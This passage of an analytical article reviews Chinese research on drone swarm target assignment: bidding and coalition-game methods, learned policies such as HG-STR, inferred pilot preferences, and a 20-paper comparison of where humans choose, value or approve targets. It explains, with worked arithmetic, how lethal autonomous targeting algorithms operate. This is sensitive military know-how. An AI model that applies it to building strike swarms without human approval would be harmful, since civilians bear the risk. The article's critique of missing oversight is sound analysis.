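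Sensor readings can also enter the function. The Beihang method for search and attack keeps a map of probable target locations and updates it with Bayes' rule. If an area has a 0.5 chance of holding a target, and the sensor detects 80 percent of targets but gives false alarms over 10 percent of empty areas, one report raises the chance to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or about 0.89. The planner uses the map to guide the next search movements, so the drones' observations change the program's objective without human input.

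Neither Zhou and colleagues nor the two-stage method include harm to civilians in their objectives or constraints. Zhou's constraints limit each drone to one target and each target to the drones it needs. The two-stage method limits range and the number of targets per drone, and requires that every target be assigned a drone. *An adaptive memetic algorithm for multi-UAV cooperative task assignment under complex constraints*, from the Beijing Institute of Technology, lists constraints for "realistic combat environments": the order of tasks, simultaneous arrival, the resources each task needs and each drone carries, and the match between a drone's abilities and the task. All of these constraints concern whether the swarm can carry out the plan.

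Civilian harm would be mathematically simple to add to the function. For example, the function could subtract a penalty of 4 for each drone sent to the second target, because people live nearby. If that target's value were 6, a drone would remove 3, less than the penalty, so the search would send none. If the value were 12, a drone would remove 6, for a net gain of 2. That exceeds the 1.25 gained by sending a third drone to the first target, so the search would send one drone to the second. A constraint forbidding the attack would apply whatever the target's value. Choosing between a penalty and a prohibition is a moral and legal decision, and someone would also have to estimate the harm.

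Even without such a term, officers may have considered civilians by removing unlawful or risky targets before the search began. But the search also determines how many drones attack a target and when, and both can affect people nearby. Zhou and colleagues' required probability limits the force used against each target, although they introduced it to save drones.

### Self-made benchmarks

Nearly every paper reports that its new algorithm beats older ones, but the researchers usually invent the scenarios for the comparison. They choose the number of drones, the targets, the values, the rival methods and often the measure of success, so an algorithm can win because the test suits it.

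Zhou and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one and two variants of it, using an efficiency index they designed. The index is higher when destruction probabilities are high and few drones are used. With a required probability of 0.85, the new method scores 68 percent higher than the old one, which had no instruction to use fewer drones. At 0.95, the advantage shrinks to 3 percent.

The two-stage paper reports a reduction of about 55 percent in total loop length, from 5.14 to 2.29 units. The new plan can serve several targets with one loop, while the older approach needs a separate loop for each, so much of the gain may come from grouping targets rather than from a better search. A separate test compares the search with NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm for problems with conflicting aims, but it uses the same invented case of 18 units against 6.

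Simplified models also make the tests easier. In the wolf-pack model of Lu and colleagues, the drones fly in straight lines at constant speed, with no obstacles or no-fly zones. Comparing heuristics with one another also does not show how close any of them comes to the best possible plan. For static weapon-target problems, researchers could now check this using fast exact methods.

Invented scenarios are hard to avoid when real missions are secret, and random data at least make it harder to tailor a test to one method. Xiao and colleagues also published their code and test settings so that other teams could run their algorithms on the same problem. Teams can use the benchmark to compare how well their algorithms maximise the same reward, but not to check whether the rewards are right.

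## Coalition games and learned assignment policies

A coalition formation game, like a heuristic search, starts from a complete assignment and improves it, but individual drones make the changes. The drones assigned to one task form a coalition, and each drone moves to another coalition if its own payoff would be higher there. The game ends at a Nash equilibrium, where no drone can gain by moving alone. The main reason for using groups, given by Wu, Peng and colleagues (2022) in *A Survey of UAV Swarm Task Allocation*, is that a single drone often cannot meet all the needs of a complex task.

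### How the drones settle

Suppose the three drones in the earlier example all start on the first target, worth 10, leaving none on the second, worth 6. Each drone has a success probability of 0.5. A drone's payoff is the expected value that its coalition would fail to remove without it.

| Drones on first / second target | Payoff of a drone on the first target | Its payoff if it moves to the second | Result |
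|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 | 1.25 | 3 | One drone moves |
| 2 / 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Both drones stay |

The drone that moved also stays, because its payoff would fall from 3 to 1.25 if it went back. The drones have reached the best division without a central computer. The move raised the drone's payoff by 1.75 and lowered the expected surviving value by the same amount, from 7.25 to 5.5. Game theorists call a game with this property a potential game. Each move lowers the expected surviving value, and the number of possible assignments is finite, so the moves must end.

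A different payoff rule can lead to a worse result. Suppose the drones in a coalition share the removed value equally and the second target is worth only 5. With all three drones on the first target, each receives 8.75 / 3, or about 2.9. A drone that moved to the second target would receive only 2.5, so all three stay, and the expected surviving value is 6.25. If one drone moved, the expected surviving value would fall to 5.

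### Pre-assignment and reassignment

Jiang and colleagues, at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, base each drone's payoff on its contribution to its coalition, as in the table. They reject a common, stricter rule that lets a drone switch coalitions only if no other drone in either coalition would be worse off. That rule blocks many useful moves and often leaves the swarm with a poor assignment.

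Their own rule can also get stuck when only a swap would improve the assignment, as in the earlier case of two strong drones and three weak ones. When the game stalls, the method saves the assignment, forces two drones from different coalitions to swap tasks, lets the game continue, and keeps the better result. Drones with low payoffs are more likely to be swapped. An idle drone, with a payoff of 0, is about four times as likely to be picked as one with a payoff of 2.

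A task's score rises with the useful resources its coalition brings, and falls with the energy the drones use and with any surplus resources. The tasks, their resource requirements and the weights are inputs. There is no separate target value, so a task that requires more resources counts for more unless a planner lowers its weights. The score should fall if a task starts late, but under the paper's settings the published formula makes it rise, probably because a minus sign is missing.

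The main simulation has 12 drones and three tasks. Each drone can take one task or none, which allows 4¹², or about 17 million, assignments. Checking them all took more than 1,300 seconds. The best assignment leaves three drones idle. The new method, a particle swarm, a grey-wolf search and an older coalition game were each run 50 times. All four found the best assignment at least once, but the new method had the highest average score. With 16 drones, the new method averaged about 96 percent of the best known score and took less than 3.5 seconds. The true optimum could be higher, because the team did not check every assignment for swarms that large.

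Jiang and colleagues then simulated three failures. The gains in the table are relative to removing the failed drone and changing nothing else.

| Failure | Reassignment | Change in total score |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 12, at the start | Idle drone 2 takes its place on task 3 | +3.41% |
| Drone 9, after 8 s | Drone 6 moves from task 2 to task 3 | +2.79% |
| Drone 7, after 15 s | None | None |

The calculation took about 0.03 seconds on average. After the second failure, task 3's score rose by about 52 percent, but task 2's fell by about 24 percent. If the tasks were attacks, the swarm would have weakened one to strengthen another, which an officer who cared most about task 2 might not have wanted. After the third failure, the remaining drones kept their tasks because of the time windows and the energy that switching would use.

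The method assumes that the drones can always communicate directly. The forced swap needs the payoffs of the whole swarm, since the chance of picking one drone depends on every other drone's payoff. Jiang and colleagues leave limited radio range and changing environments to future work.

### A patent for large swarms

Jiang is also an inventor of Chinese patent CN119440034B, which his university filed in September 2024. Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster distributed dynamic target distribution method based on preference alliance game*, argue for automating target assignment because large swarms have so many aircraft and such frequent failures that an operator can hardly assign and adjust every aircraft's target. The patent mentions rescue and reconnaissance as well as combat, but its formulas concern strikes.

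Each aircraft can attack one target or stand by. Its estimated chance of success falls with the distance to the target and with the length of the direct route that crosses no-fly zones. The aircraft in a coalition share the benefit of a successful strike. When choosing a move, each aircraft also uses a wider index that includes its neighbours' chosen targets, which should reduce the problem with shared payoffs described above.

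An aircraft that finds a better target calculates how much its index would rise if it switched and sends this number to its neighbours. It switches only if its gain is larger than all of theirs. If aircraft A, B and C are linked in a line and have possible gains of 3, 1 and 2, A and C switch and B waits. Without such a rule, too many aircraft could switch at the same time. If all three drones in the first example left the first target together, the expected surviving value would rise from 7.25 to 10.75. Neighbours with equal gains both stay where they are, so identical aircraft might need an extra rule to break ties.

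The patent treats the target list and the benefit of hitting each target as inputs. The swarm assigns drones to targets and changes the assignments in flight, and the claimed procedure has no step in which a person approves them. An operator who cannot manage every assignment could still approve the target list, which is a much smaller job.

### From bids to a trained network

A learned policy replaces bids and payoff comparisons with a neural network that takes the situation as input and outputs a choice. In reinforcement learning, the usual training method, engineers run the network through many simulated missions. A reward formula scores the outcomes, and the training program adjusts the network to make choices with good outcomes more likely. Most of the computing happens during training, so a drone on a real mission needs only one pass through the network to make a choice. Jiang and colleagues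 prefer a game partly because they consider such training difficult and slow.

The reward serves much the same purpose as the fitness function in a heuristic search, but it is applied during training, before the mission. An officer who changes a target value in a search program can run the search again. A trained network can respond to the new value only if it takes target values as inputs; otherwise, engineers have to retrain it.

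Sometimes the network also estimates how important the targets are. In *Graph attention-driven reinforcement learning*, Wu, Ma and colleagues train drones to intercept groups of enemy drones. One part of their system weights each group by importance, and these weights shape the reward from which the drones learn. People still design the system, but they don't have to enter a value for each group.

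Engineers can also forbid some choices with a mask, which sets their probability to zero. If a network gives three targets probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a mask removes the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Method for Collaborative Target Assignment Against Heterogeneous UAV Swarms* (2026), from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Shenzhen MSU-BIT University, uses masks to rule out unavailable interceptors and stop several from wasting fire on one target. The same technique could exclude targets that an officer has not approved, although the paper's abstract does not describe this use.

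Other designs train task assignment and path planning together. *Bidirectional Task-Motion Planning Based on Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Confrontation* (2025) uses an upper layer to allocate tasks and a lower layer to plan paths. The upper layer adjusts to what the lower layer has learned to carry out, so it does not assign tasks the drones cannot reach.

### How HG-STR chooses

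The most widely reported learned policy is Heterogeneous Graph Spatio-Temporal Reasoning (HG-STR), from a team led by Zhang Dong at Northwestern Polytechnical University. *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations under local observation* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy, which is designed for drones that both search and attack, see only part of the battlefield and often lose contact with one another. The policy has four main parts.

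The first is a local graph, in which each drone represents what it knows as a network of points and links, with itself at the centre. Each point is a drone, a moving target or a search area. According to IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns*, a drone's point holds its position, speed, remaining ammunition and earlier assignments, and a target's point holds its location and how much more damage it would take to destroy it. The network processes each kind of link differently, since being close to a target means something different from being close to another drone.

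A memory unit carries information from one moment to the next. It is a gated recurrent unit, a standard component that mixes old memory with new input. In simplified form:

new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × new input

The network sets z between 0 and 1 at each step. If the old memory is 8, the new input is 4 and z is 0.25, the new memory is 7. When a target passes out of view, a low z preserves what the drone saw earlier, so its decisions do not swing back and forth. But the target may have moved on and another vehicle may have taken its place, so the drone cannot identify the vehicle from memory alone when the view returns.

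The third part filters incoming messages by giving each one a weight, for instance 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three neighbours, and combining them by weight. Training determines how the network assigns these weights, so that a few useful messages can count for more than many unimportant ones when radio links are poor.

Finally, a pointer network makes the choice by scoring every item on a list of any length. An ordinary network with ten outputs could not choose an eleventh target. Suppose two search areas score 1 and 0 and a known target scores 2. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. If the drone then finds a second target that scores 3, the new target gets a probability of about 0.64 and the old one falls to about 0.24. The drone can switch from searching to attacking, or from one target to another, in a single step. The network also decides how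 much of a resource to commit, and a lower layer carries out the command.

### The "100 percent kill rate"

Zhang and colleagues report that in simulation the task completion rate was 37.14 percent higher than with traditional rule-based methods. Each decision took milliseconds, compared with seconds for methods that optimise the whole assignment. Even with a very short communication range, the swarm had a task success rate of 94 percent.

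The abstract does not mention the "100 percent kill rate" of the headlines. SOFX's *China Unveils AI Drone Swarm Algorithm* (2026) attributes the figure to the researchers and says it comes from simulations. IBTimes UK reports that ten drones found and destroyed all their assigned targets in an area of 100 by 100 kilometres, taking 6.6 milliseconds per decision. The figure is therefore the share of simulated targets that the swarm destroyed. If the swarm also completed every task in the comparison with rule-based methods, those methods completed about 73 percent if the 37.14 is a relative gain in percent, or about 63 percent if it is in percentage points.

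A kill rate does not measure mistakes, so in a simulation that contained only targets, a drone that attacked everything it detected could also score 100 percent. DroneXL (2026) says a perfect score reflects the simulator as much as the software, and lists civilians, deception, weather and damaged sensors among the factors that would lower performance in combat. Its description of the method goes further than the abstract by including forests, ridgelines and jamming sources in the graph. The headlines also stressed jamming, but the abstract's figure for poor communications is 94 percent.

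Press reports disagree about who suggested that a swarm could be sent out with the single order to "find and kill them all". IBTimes UK credits the idea to the study, while SOFX attributes the words to a Beijing defence expert who spoke to the *South China Morning Post*. Theatrum Belli's *Des chercheurs chinois publient un algorithme* adds that this expert was anonymous and had no part in the research. SOFX quotes the researchers as planning to run the algorithm on small onboard computers and test it in flight. They also want it to handle delayed signals and corrupted data.

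### From the 2022 contract net to HG-STR

Zhang Dong also co-wrote Qin and colleagues' 2022 contract-net paper, in which drones bid for targets they find in flight. The two designs differ on most of the six decision points.

| Decision point | Contract net, 2022 | HG-STR, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target list | Six known targets, plus any that the drones detect | Targets that enter a drone's local graph |
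| Target values | Part of the calculation of each bid | Part of the network's scores |
| Objective and constraints | Written rules for bids and limits on tasks | Mostly built into the network during training |
| Pairing | Leaders compare bids and award targets | Each drone's network chooses |
| Approval | No step for a person | No step for a person in the abstract |
| Changes in flight | New bidding after a failure or a detection | A new choice at every decision step |

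The largest change is in how easily a person could follow and interrupt the process. In the contract net, an officer could delay the announcement of a new target or compare the bids, but HG-STR has no such announcement. It takes 6.6 milliseconds per decision, so a drone could make about 150 decisions a second. An officer could not review each of them, though most would probably repeat the one before.

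Approval could still fit into the design, because a pointer network can choose only from the items on its list. A program could keep each new target off the list until an officer accepts it, while the drone keeps searching. If the link to the officer failed, the swarm could attack only the targets already accepted.

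## Designs that give a person a part in the assignment

Some Chinese designs give a person a part in the assignment. That person may choose between finished plans, set the weights in a formula, step in when the drones decide badly, or confirm a plan before the drones carry it out. Neither the 2022 contract net nor the abstract on HG-STR describes a step for a person.

### Choosing from a set of trade-offs

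In *A multi/single-objective transform-based approach for combat task re-assignment* (2024), by Zhang Jiandong and colleagues, a pilot chooses one of several plans that a program has prepared. One of the researchers works at an air force equipment office in Shenyang, and the rest work at Northwestern Polytechnical University. They model a formation of crewed fighters rather than a drone swarm, but a ground operator could choose a plan for a swarm in the same way.

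In the test case, six fighters intercept ten incoming aircraft. The program scores every plan on two kinds of threat and tries to keep both low. One is spatial threat, which depends on height, angle, speed and distance. The other compares the combat effectiveness of the fighters with that of the aircraft they would attack. Lowering one score often raises the other, so the program returns a Pareto front, the set of plans for which no other plan is better on one score and at least as good on the other.

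Suppose a program scores five drone plans from 0 to 10 on surviving target value and on risk to the drones, where lower scores are better.

| Plan | Surviving value | Risk to the drones | On the front? | Weights on surviving value that make it the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | Yes | Above 0.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Yes | 0.375 to 0.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | Yes | None |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | Yes | Below 0.375 |
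| 5 | 5 | 6 | No | None |

Plan 5 can be ruled out because plan 2 is better on both measures. Someone has to choose among the other four by deciding how much risk to accept for a lower surviving value.

Zhang Jiandong and colleagues describe the pilot as the decision-maker and the program as an assistant. Their program offers the pilot 14 plans. If each target gets one fighter, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible assignments, so the program eliminates nearly all of them before the pilot chooses. The pilot's choice settles the pairing for the ten known aircraft, and flying the chosen plan amounts to approving it. But the pilot doesn't choose the two measures the program uses to score plans, and would never see a plan that scored slightly worse on both but left more fuel for the return flight.

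### From a choice to a weight

If a fighter fails or a new enemy appears, the program has to change the plan quickly. It does this with a contract net, which needs a single score for each option, so the program works out from the pilot's earlier choice how much each measure should count. In the drone example, the score would be:

score = k × surviving value + (1 − k) × risk

The program looks for a weight k that gives the chosen plan the lowest score. If the operator chose plan 2, its score, 3k + 4(1 − k), must be lower than plan 1's score, k + 8(1 − k), so k must be below 2/3. It must also be lower than plan 4's score, 8k + (1 − k), so k must be above 3/8. Any weight between these limits fits the choice.

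Plan 3 is on the front, but no weight selects it because plan 2 or plan 4 always has a lower weighted total. If the operator picks such a plan, the method uses the weights of the nearest plan that has them. For plan 3 that is plan 4, which is 2.8 away on a graph of the two scores, while plan 2 is 3.2 away. The program would therefore put more than 62.5 percent of the weight on avoiding risk, although the operator had chosen a riskier plan than plan 4. Zhang Jiandong and colleagues point out that any method that adds up weighted measures will never return a plan like plan 3, whatever the weights.

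To test the method, they picked three of the 14 plans, A, B and C, as if three different people had chosen them. A new search with the inferred weights found the same three plans. This confirms the arithmetic, but because the decision-makers are hypothetical, the test provides little evidence about whether the weights match what a real pilot wants.

The researchers then removed fighter 5, which had targets 2 and 5 in all three plans.

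| Plan chosen before the mission | Weight on spatial threat | Changes after the loss of fighter 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.77 | Targets 2 and 5 go to fighter 2 |
| B | 0.51 | Targets 2 and 5 go to fighter 2; target 7 moves from fighter 2 to fighter 6 |
| C | 0.40 | Target 2 goes to fighter 2 and target 5 to fighter 1; target 6 moves from fighter 2 to fighter 6 |

The reassignment took less than half a second. The earlier choice affects the result. Under the weights of someone who chose C, the total threat would have been about 26 percent higher with the reassignment for A than with the one for C.

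### Old choices and new targets

Zhang Jiandong and colleagues conclude that their method carries the decision-maker's preferences over into the reassignment. This is only partly true, even when the targets stay the same, because many different weights are consistent with the same choice. In the drone example, an operator who chose plan 2 could have a k of either 0.6 or 0.4. Suppose the swarm then loses a drone and has two options left, the first with a surviving value of 2 and a risk of 7, the second with a surviving value of 5 and a risk of 4. With k = 0.6, the first option is better because its score is lower, 4.0 against 4.6. With k = 0.4, the second is better, with 4.4 against 5.0.

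The published figures suggest that this could happen in the fighter case too. At a weight of 0.6 on spatial threat, plan A still beats B and C, but the reassignment for B scores better than the one for A. One of the other eleven plans may rule out that weight, but the program could also narrow the range by having the pilot compare a few more plans.

The definition of the second measure is also doubtful. The printed formula gives the highest "threat" when a fighter is at least 1.5 times as effective as its opponent, and zero when it is far weaker. A high value is therefore an advantage, yet the program tries to minimise it. This may only be a misprint, but the paper also describes the person who chose A as caring more about combat effectiveness, although the weight on that measure is just 0.23. A program with a reversed measure will infer the wrong preference from the pilot's choice and keep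 acting on it.

The paper lists the discovery of a new enemy as a reason to reassign, but it simulates only the loss of a fighter. A new enemy is a harder test, because the inferred weights can help decide which aircraft should attack it but not whether to attack it at all. A pilot who accepted a high risk to stop ten known attackers might not accept the same risk for an unidentified eleventh aircraft.

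The program also cannot infer from the operator's choice how much the operator cares about factors on which the plans did not differ. Suppose an operator plans a strike on ten ground targets, none of them near civilians. No plan is then better than another at avoiding civilian harm, so the program cannot infer a weight for it, even if the operator cares about it most. If the swarm later finds a target beside a village, a program using the old weights will not account for harm to the villagers.

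The method still has advantages. A pilot in combat may have no time to study new plans, and weights that an engineer fixed years earlier would reflect the pilot's wishes even less than inferred ones. In air defence, the pilot may also have decided to stop every attacker, so a new attacker raises fewer questions than a new ground target would. The program could use the inferred weights for the original targets and leave new targets alone until the pilot accepts them.

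### Crewed aircraft that lead drones

Chinese researchers also study formations in which a crewed aircraft leads drones. *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative combat system*, a review by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), grades such teams by how closely the aircraft are connected.

| Level | Role of the crewed aircraft |
|---|---|
| 1 | Exchanges data with the drones through a ground station |
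| 2 | Receives the drones' data directly |
| 3 | Controls the drones' payloads |
| 4 | Controls the drones' flight |
| 5 | Controls the drones' launch and recovery |

None of these levels specifies who chooses the targets, since control of a payload could mean turning a camera or releasing a weapon. The drones also become more autonomous with each level. At level 3 they can replan their tasks when the situation changes. At level 5 the crew has the most controls but needs them least, because the drones learn and organise themselves.

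Much of the work on assignment in such teams comes from the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an, where Yao Peiyang, Wan Lujun and Zhong Yun have written a series of papers. In *Distributed task allocation method of manned/unmanned combat Agents* (2013), Wan, Yao and Sun use an auction in which groups of aircraft bid together, to reduce the work of building a plan for each aircraft. The abstract doesn't mention any decision by a crew.

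A year later, Wan, Yao and colleagues (2014), in *Distributed cooperative target assignment method of manned combat agents and unmanned combat agents*, gave the crewed aircraft "limited control" over the drones. Their method extends the contract net and assigns each target both to a drone and to the crewed aircraft that controls that drone, which makes the crewed aircraft responsible for particular targets. In simulation, the method found good assignments with little radio traffic but took slightly more computing time. Nothing in the abstract indicates that the crew must choose or approve the targets, so an onboard computer could do all the bidding.

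Judging by their titles, the group's later papers focus more on the crew. The review lists a 2016 paper by Zhong and Yao on allocating decisions in mixed formations and a 2018 paper on intervention that draws on human-factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. Zhong, Yao and colleagues (2021) then published *Interactive cooperative decision-making of manned-unmanned aerial vehicle combat system based on HFCM*.

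*Human/unmanned-aerial-vehicle team collaborative decision-making with limited intervention* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, Northwestern Polytechnical, 2015) describes a team in which the drones make their own decisions and the crewed leader has three ways to intervene, each for a different level of decision. The leader's role resembles that of a human on the loop. The drones reason with fuzzy cognitive maps, which are networks of concepts joined by links of different strengths. For instance, if the link from "threat" to "retreat" has a strength of 0.7, a threat of 0.8 adds 0.56 to the tendency to retreat. In the researchers' simulations, limited intervention kept the decisions workable and reduced the leader's workload.

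*Design method of organizational structure for MAVs and UAVs heterogeneous team* (2018), also from Northwestern Polytechnical, defines who cooperates with whom, who supervises whom and who authorises whose decisions, and lets the drones' autonomy vary. "Authorisation" could mean approving each attack, or it could mean giving the drones standing permission to decide for themselves, which would leave a crew with far less control.

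Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Research on MAV-UAV cooperative air combat maneuver decision*, observe that most research on drone air combat assumes fully autonomous decisions and that studies of limited supervision are rare. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2024) want the crew and the drones to work together with less explicit communication, modeled on the tacit understanding between members of a good team. Their *Human-Centered UAV–MAV Teaming in Adversarial Scenarios* combines the prediction of intentions with reinforcement learning. As with the inferred weights, a pilot's influence on such drones would depend on how well a program infers what the pilot wants.

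### A crew that receives tasks

Zhang Jiandong also co-wrote *Multi-agent collaborative task pre-allocation based on improved sand cat swarm optimization algorithm* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its method allocates 25 reconnaissance and attack tasks against ground targets among eight aircraft, some crewed and some uncrewed. Here a commander directly sets the weights for the benefit of the tasks, the threat to the aircraft and the distance flown. A command centre decides how many aircraft each task needs.

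The crew makes no decisions in this model and is one of the resources that the program assigns. The search, which imitates the hunting of sand cats, gives each task a number. The whole part identifies the aircraft and the decimal part sets the order, so tasks numbered 2.5 and 2.2 both go to aircraft 2, which does the 2.2 task first. The code does not distinguish between aircraft with and without a pilot. Each aircraft has a probability of surviving each task and a value that rates its overall performance, but no attribute represents a pilot's life.

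The commander has influence, but the weights are hard to interpret. In the simulation, they were 0.3 for benefit, 0.4 for threat and 0.3 for distance. The program scales the three measures before adding them, dividing the benefit by the highest task value in the set. A benefit of 50 counts as 0.5 if the highest value is 100, but only as 0.25 if someone adds a task worth 200. The threat still counts as much as before, so the program gives avoiding threat more priority relative to benefit in all the old tasks, although the commander has not changed the weights. A commander who compared finished plans, as in the fighter study, would at least see this effect.

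Zhou and colleagues use their method only for pre-assignment, when there is plenty of time to compute. A person could check the plan at that stage, but the model has no step for this.

### Guidance through a language model

A supervisor who wants to change a plan during a mission may find it easier to give instructions in words than to adjust weights. In *Human-Informed Adaptive Swarm Mission Planning in Dynamic Adversarial Environments*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Shanghai University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and a Chinese academy of military medical science, propose using a large language model to turn the supervisor's guidance into constraints and help adjust the mission's objectives. An evolutionary algorithm, a relative of the genetic algorithm, then changes the plan only for a selected group of robots.

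In simulated missions with danger zones that were not mapped beforehand, the robots met more deadlines and followed safety limits better, and the solver needed less computation. The supervisor influences two of the six decision points: the objective and constraints, and the changes in flight.

The supervisor's influence depends on how the language model translates words into constraints. If a supervisor says "keep out of the valley for now", the model has to determine which area this means and when the order ends. It also has to choose between a ban and a penalty that a valuable enough task could outweigh. The abstract calls the framework "human-in-the-loop", but guiding a plan is different from approving an attack. It also does not describe the supervisor checking new constraints before they take effect.

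### A step to confirm or reject the plan

Only one of these designs, a system for disaster rescue, has an explicit step in which an operator confirms or rejects the program's plan. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), at Northwestern Polytechnical University and a laboratory in Chongqing, describe it in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*. A systematic search of the Chinese literature might well find other designs with such a step.

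The operator explains the mission by voice or by marking an image. A language model turns this into a structured request with a task, target, priority and constraints, then writes the code the drones will follow. The operator sees a short summary and can also open the model's reasoning and the code. If the operator rejects the plan, the correction becomes a high-priority constraint and the model plans again. The drones start only after the operator confirms.

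Ji and colleagues tested the system with ten operators, from novices to experts. Each tried four methods in ten simulated disaster areas, for a total of 400 trials. Three drones had to map the area, search for survivors and relay messages, and a single collision or lost link counted as failure.

| Method | Missions completed | Average time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the code | 87% | 1,295 s | 71.2 |
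| Language model alone | 11% | 393 s | 68.5 |
| New system without confirmation | 62% | 387 s | 42.8 |
| New system with confirmation | 94% | 463 s | 28.3 |

Human feedback raised the success rate by 32 percentage points and added 76 seconds to the average mission. Failed missions often end early, which may account for some of the extra time. Writing code by hand is also a slow baseline, since an operator with ordinary control software would not have to do it.

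Part of the gain may come from operators having information that the language model lacked, rather than from better judgement. Half of the failures without confirmation involved zones of strong wind that appeared after the mission had begun. In the paper's example, an operator hears a weather alert and tells the system to avoid the northwest. The workload results are inconsistent. In the results table, operators who had to review plans felt less strain than those who did not, but the text says the review caused a small increase.

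Confirmation also missed some errors, since 6 percent of the missions still failed. An operator with three drones can read the summary and perhaps some of the code, but with a hundred drones, most operators would have to rely on the summary, which comes from the same language model as the plan.

An attack swarm could use the same procedure, but it would need a second confirmation for any target found later. That confirmation depends on a radio link. A rescue team can try to maintain its link with a relay drone, but an enemy may jam an attack swarm's link.

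## What a comparison of papers and patents shows

Anyone looking for designs that give a person a part in the assignment can easily find them, so examples alone do not show how common they are. A comparison of 20 recent Chinese papers in which an algorithm assigns attacks or interceptions gives a better idea. Earlier sections described 15 of these papers, and the other five date from 2022 to 2026. The comparison excludes papers on rescue, pure reconnaissance or unspecified tasks, as well as the older work on crewed aircraft that lead drones.

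### Five further papers

*Multi aircraft cooperative guidance technology considering collision avoidance constraint task allocation* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to keep drones from colliding on their way to moving targets. The program looks for pairings of drones and targets that keep the total path short, and it considers which drones would come too close to each other. In 1,000 simulated runs with 36 drones and 36 targets in formation, the drones avoided all collisions 8.2 percent of the time when they only dodged one another in flight, and 76.5 percent of the time when the program also considered collisions in choosing the pairings. The target list gives each target's position but not its value. Since each target gets one drone, values would not change which targets the swarm attacks.

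*Multi-UAV Collaborative Search and Attack Mission Decision-Making in Unknown Environments* (2023) deals with drones that first have to find their targets. The program maximises:

η × J_r + (1 − η) × J_a

J_r is the share of the area that the drones have searched, and J_a is the total score of the targets they have attacked. The switch η is 1 for reconnaissance and 0 for an attack, so the formula never weighs one against the other. If a drone could either search another 5 percent of the area or attack a target with a score of 3, something outside the formula would have to set η. The paper also assumes that every drone can decide independently, which is mathematically convenient because it splits one large central problem into a smaller one for each drone.

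In *Task Graph Generation for Heterogeneous UAV Swarms in Partially Observable Adversarial Environments* (2026), a blue swarm defends a boundary. Red targets may fly straight at it, go around the flank, jam the defenders or act as decoys. The program has only limited observations, which don't include a target's true position or which of these four behaviors it is following. It uses them to determine which tasks should exist and which drones should do them, so it could create a task for a convincing decoy. But everything red is hostile by definition, so the program does not have to determine whether an object is a lawful target.

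*Role Assignment Mechanism of Unmanned Swarm Organization Reconstruction* (2022) simulates a strike with 15 combat missions by uncrewed vehicles, drones and patrol missiles. The available aircraft include 15 reconnaissance drones, 18 attack drones and 20 "decision" drones, so decision-making is one of the roles given to aircraft. War experts estimate how long each task will take. These estimates affect the plan, but they don't amount to choosing targets.

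*Cooperative Task Reconstruction Allocation for Unmanned Swarm Systems* (Yu, Hua and colleagues, 2024) combines reconnaissance, strike and assessment tasks. One of its two types of algorithm assigns the tasks before the operation to maximise the overall benefit.

### Twenty papers and six decision points

In the table, "given" means that the paper does not explain where an input comes from, or that the researchers wrote a formula that nobody in the mission sets. A dash means that the document does not mention the decision. An asterisk means that the marks in that row are based only on an abstract or part of the model description.

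| Paper | Target list | Target values | Objective and constraints | Pairing | Approval | Changes in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, required destruction probability (2021) | Given | Given | Given | Program | – | – |
| *Dynamic Discrete Pigeon-Inspired Optimization* (2021)* | Program | – | Program | Program | – | Program |
| Qin and colleagues (2022) | Given and program | Program | Given | Program | – | Program |
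| *Role Assignment Mechanism* (2022)* | Given | – | Given and human | Program | – | Program |
| Zheng and colleagues (2023)* | Given | – | Given | Program | – | – |
| *Multi-UAV Collaborative Search and Attack* (2023)* | Program | Given | Given | Program | – | Program |
| Chen and colleagues, compensation auction (2024)* | Given | Given | Given | Program | – | – |
| Yu and colleagues (2024)* | Given | – | Given | Program | – | Program |
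| Zhang Jiandong and colleagues (2024) | Given | Program | Human | Human and program | Human | Program |
| Lyu and colleagues (2025) | Given | Given | Given | Program | – | – |
| Jiang and colleagues (2025) | Given | – | Given | Program | – | Program |
| *A Two-Stage Multi-UAV Task Allocation Approach* (2025) | Given | Given | Given | Program | – | – |
| *Autonomous Teaming and Task Collaboration* (2025) | Given | Given | Given | Program | – | Program |
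| Zhang and colleagues, HG-STR (2026)* | Program | Program | Given | Program | – | Program |
| Ji and colleagues, missile swarms (2026)* | Given | – | Given | Program | – | Program |
| *Reinforcement Learning-Based Method* (2026)* | Given | – | Given | Program | – | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, sand cat search (2026) | Given | Given | Human | Program | – | – |
| *Task Graph Generation* (2026)* | Program | – | – | Program | – | Program |
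| Wu and colleagues, graph attention* | Given | Program | Given | Program | – | – |
| *Multi-UAV cooperative air combat target assignment method** | Given | Human and program | Given | Program | – | – |

The counts are:

| Decision point | Human | Program | Given | Mixed | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target list | 0 | 4 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Target values | 0 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Objective and constraints | 2 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
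| Pairing | 0 | 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Approval | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Changes in flight | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Known targets usually come from outside the algorithm. In 16 of the 20 papers, the program starts with a target list, although one of these lets the drones add to it. None of the 20 descriptions includes a person who draws up the list.

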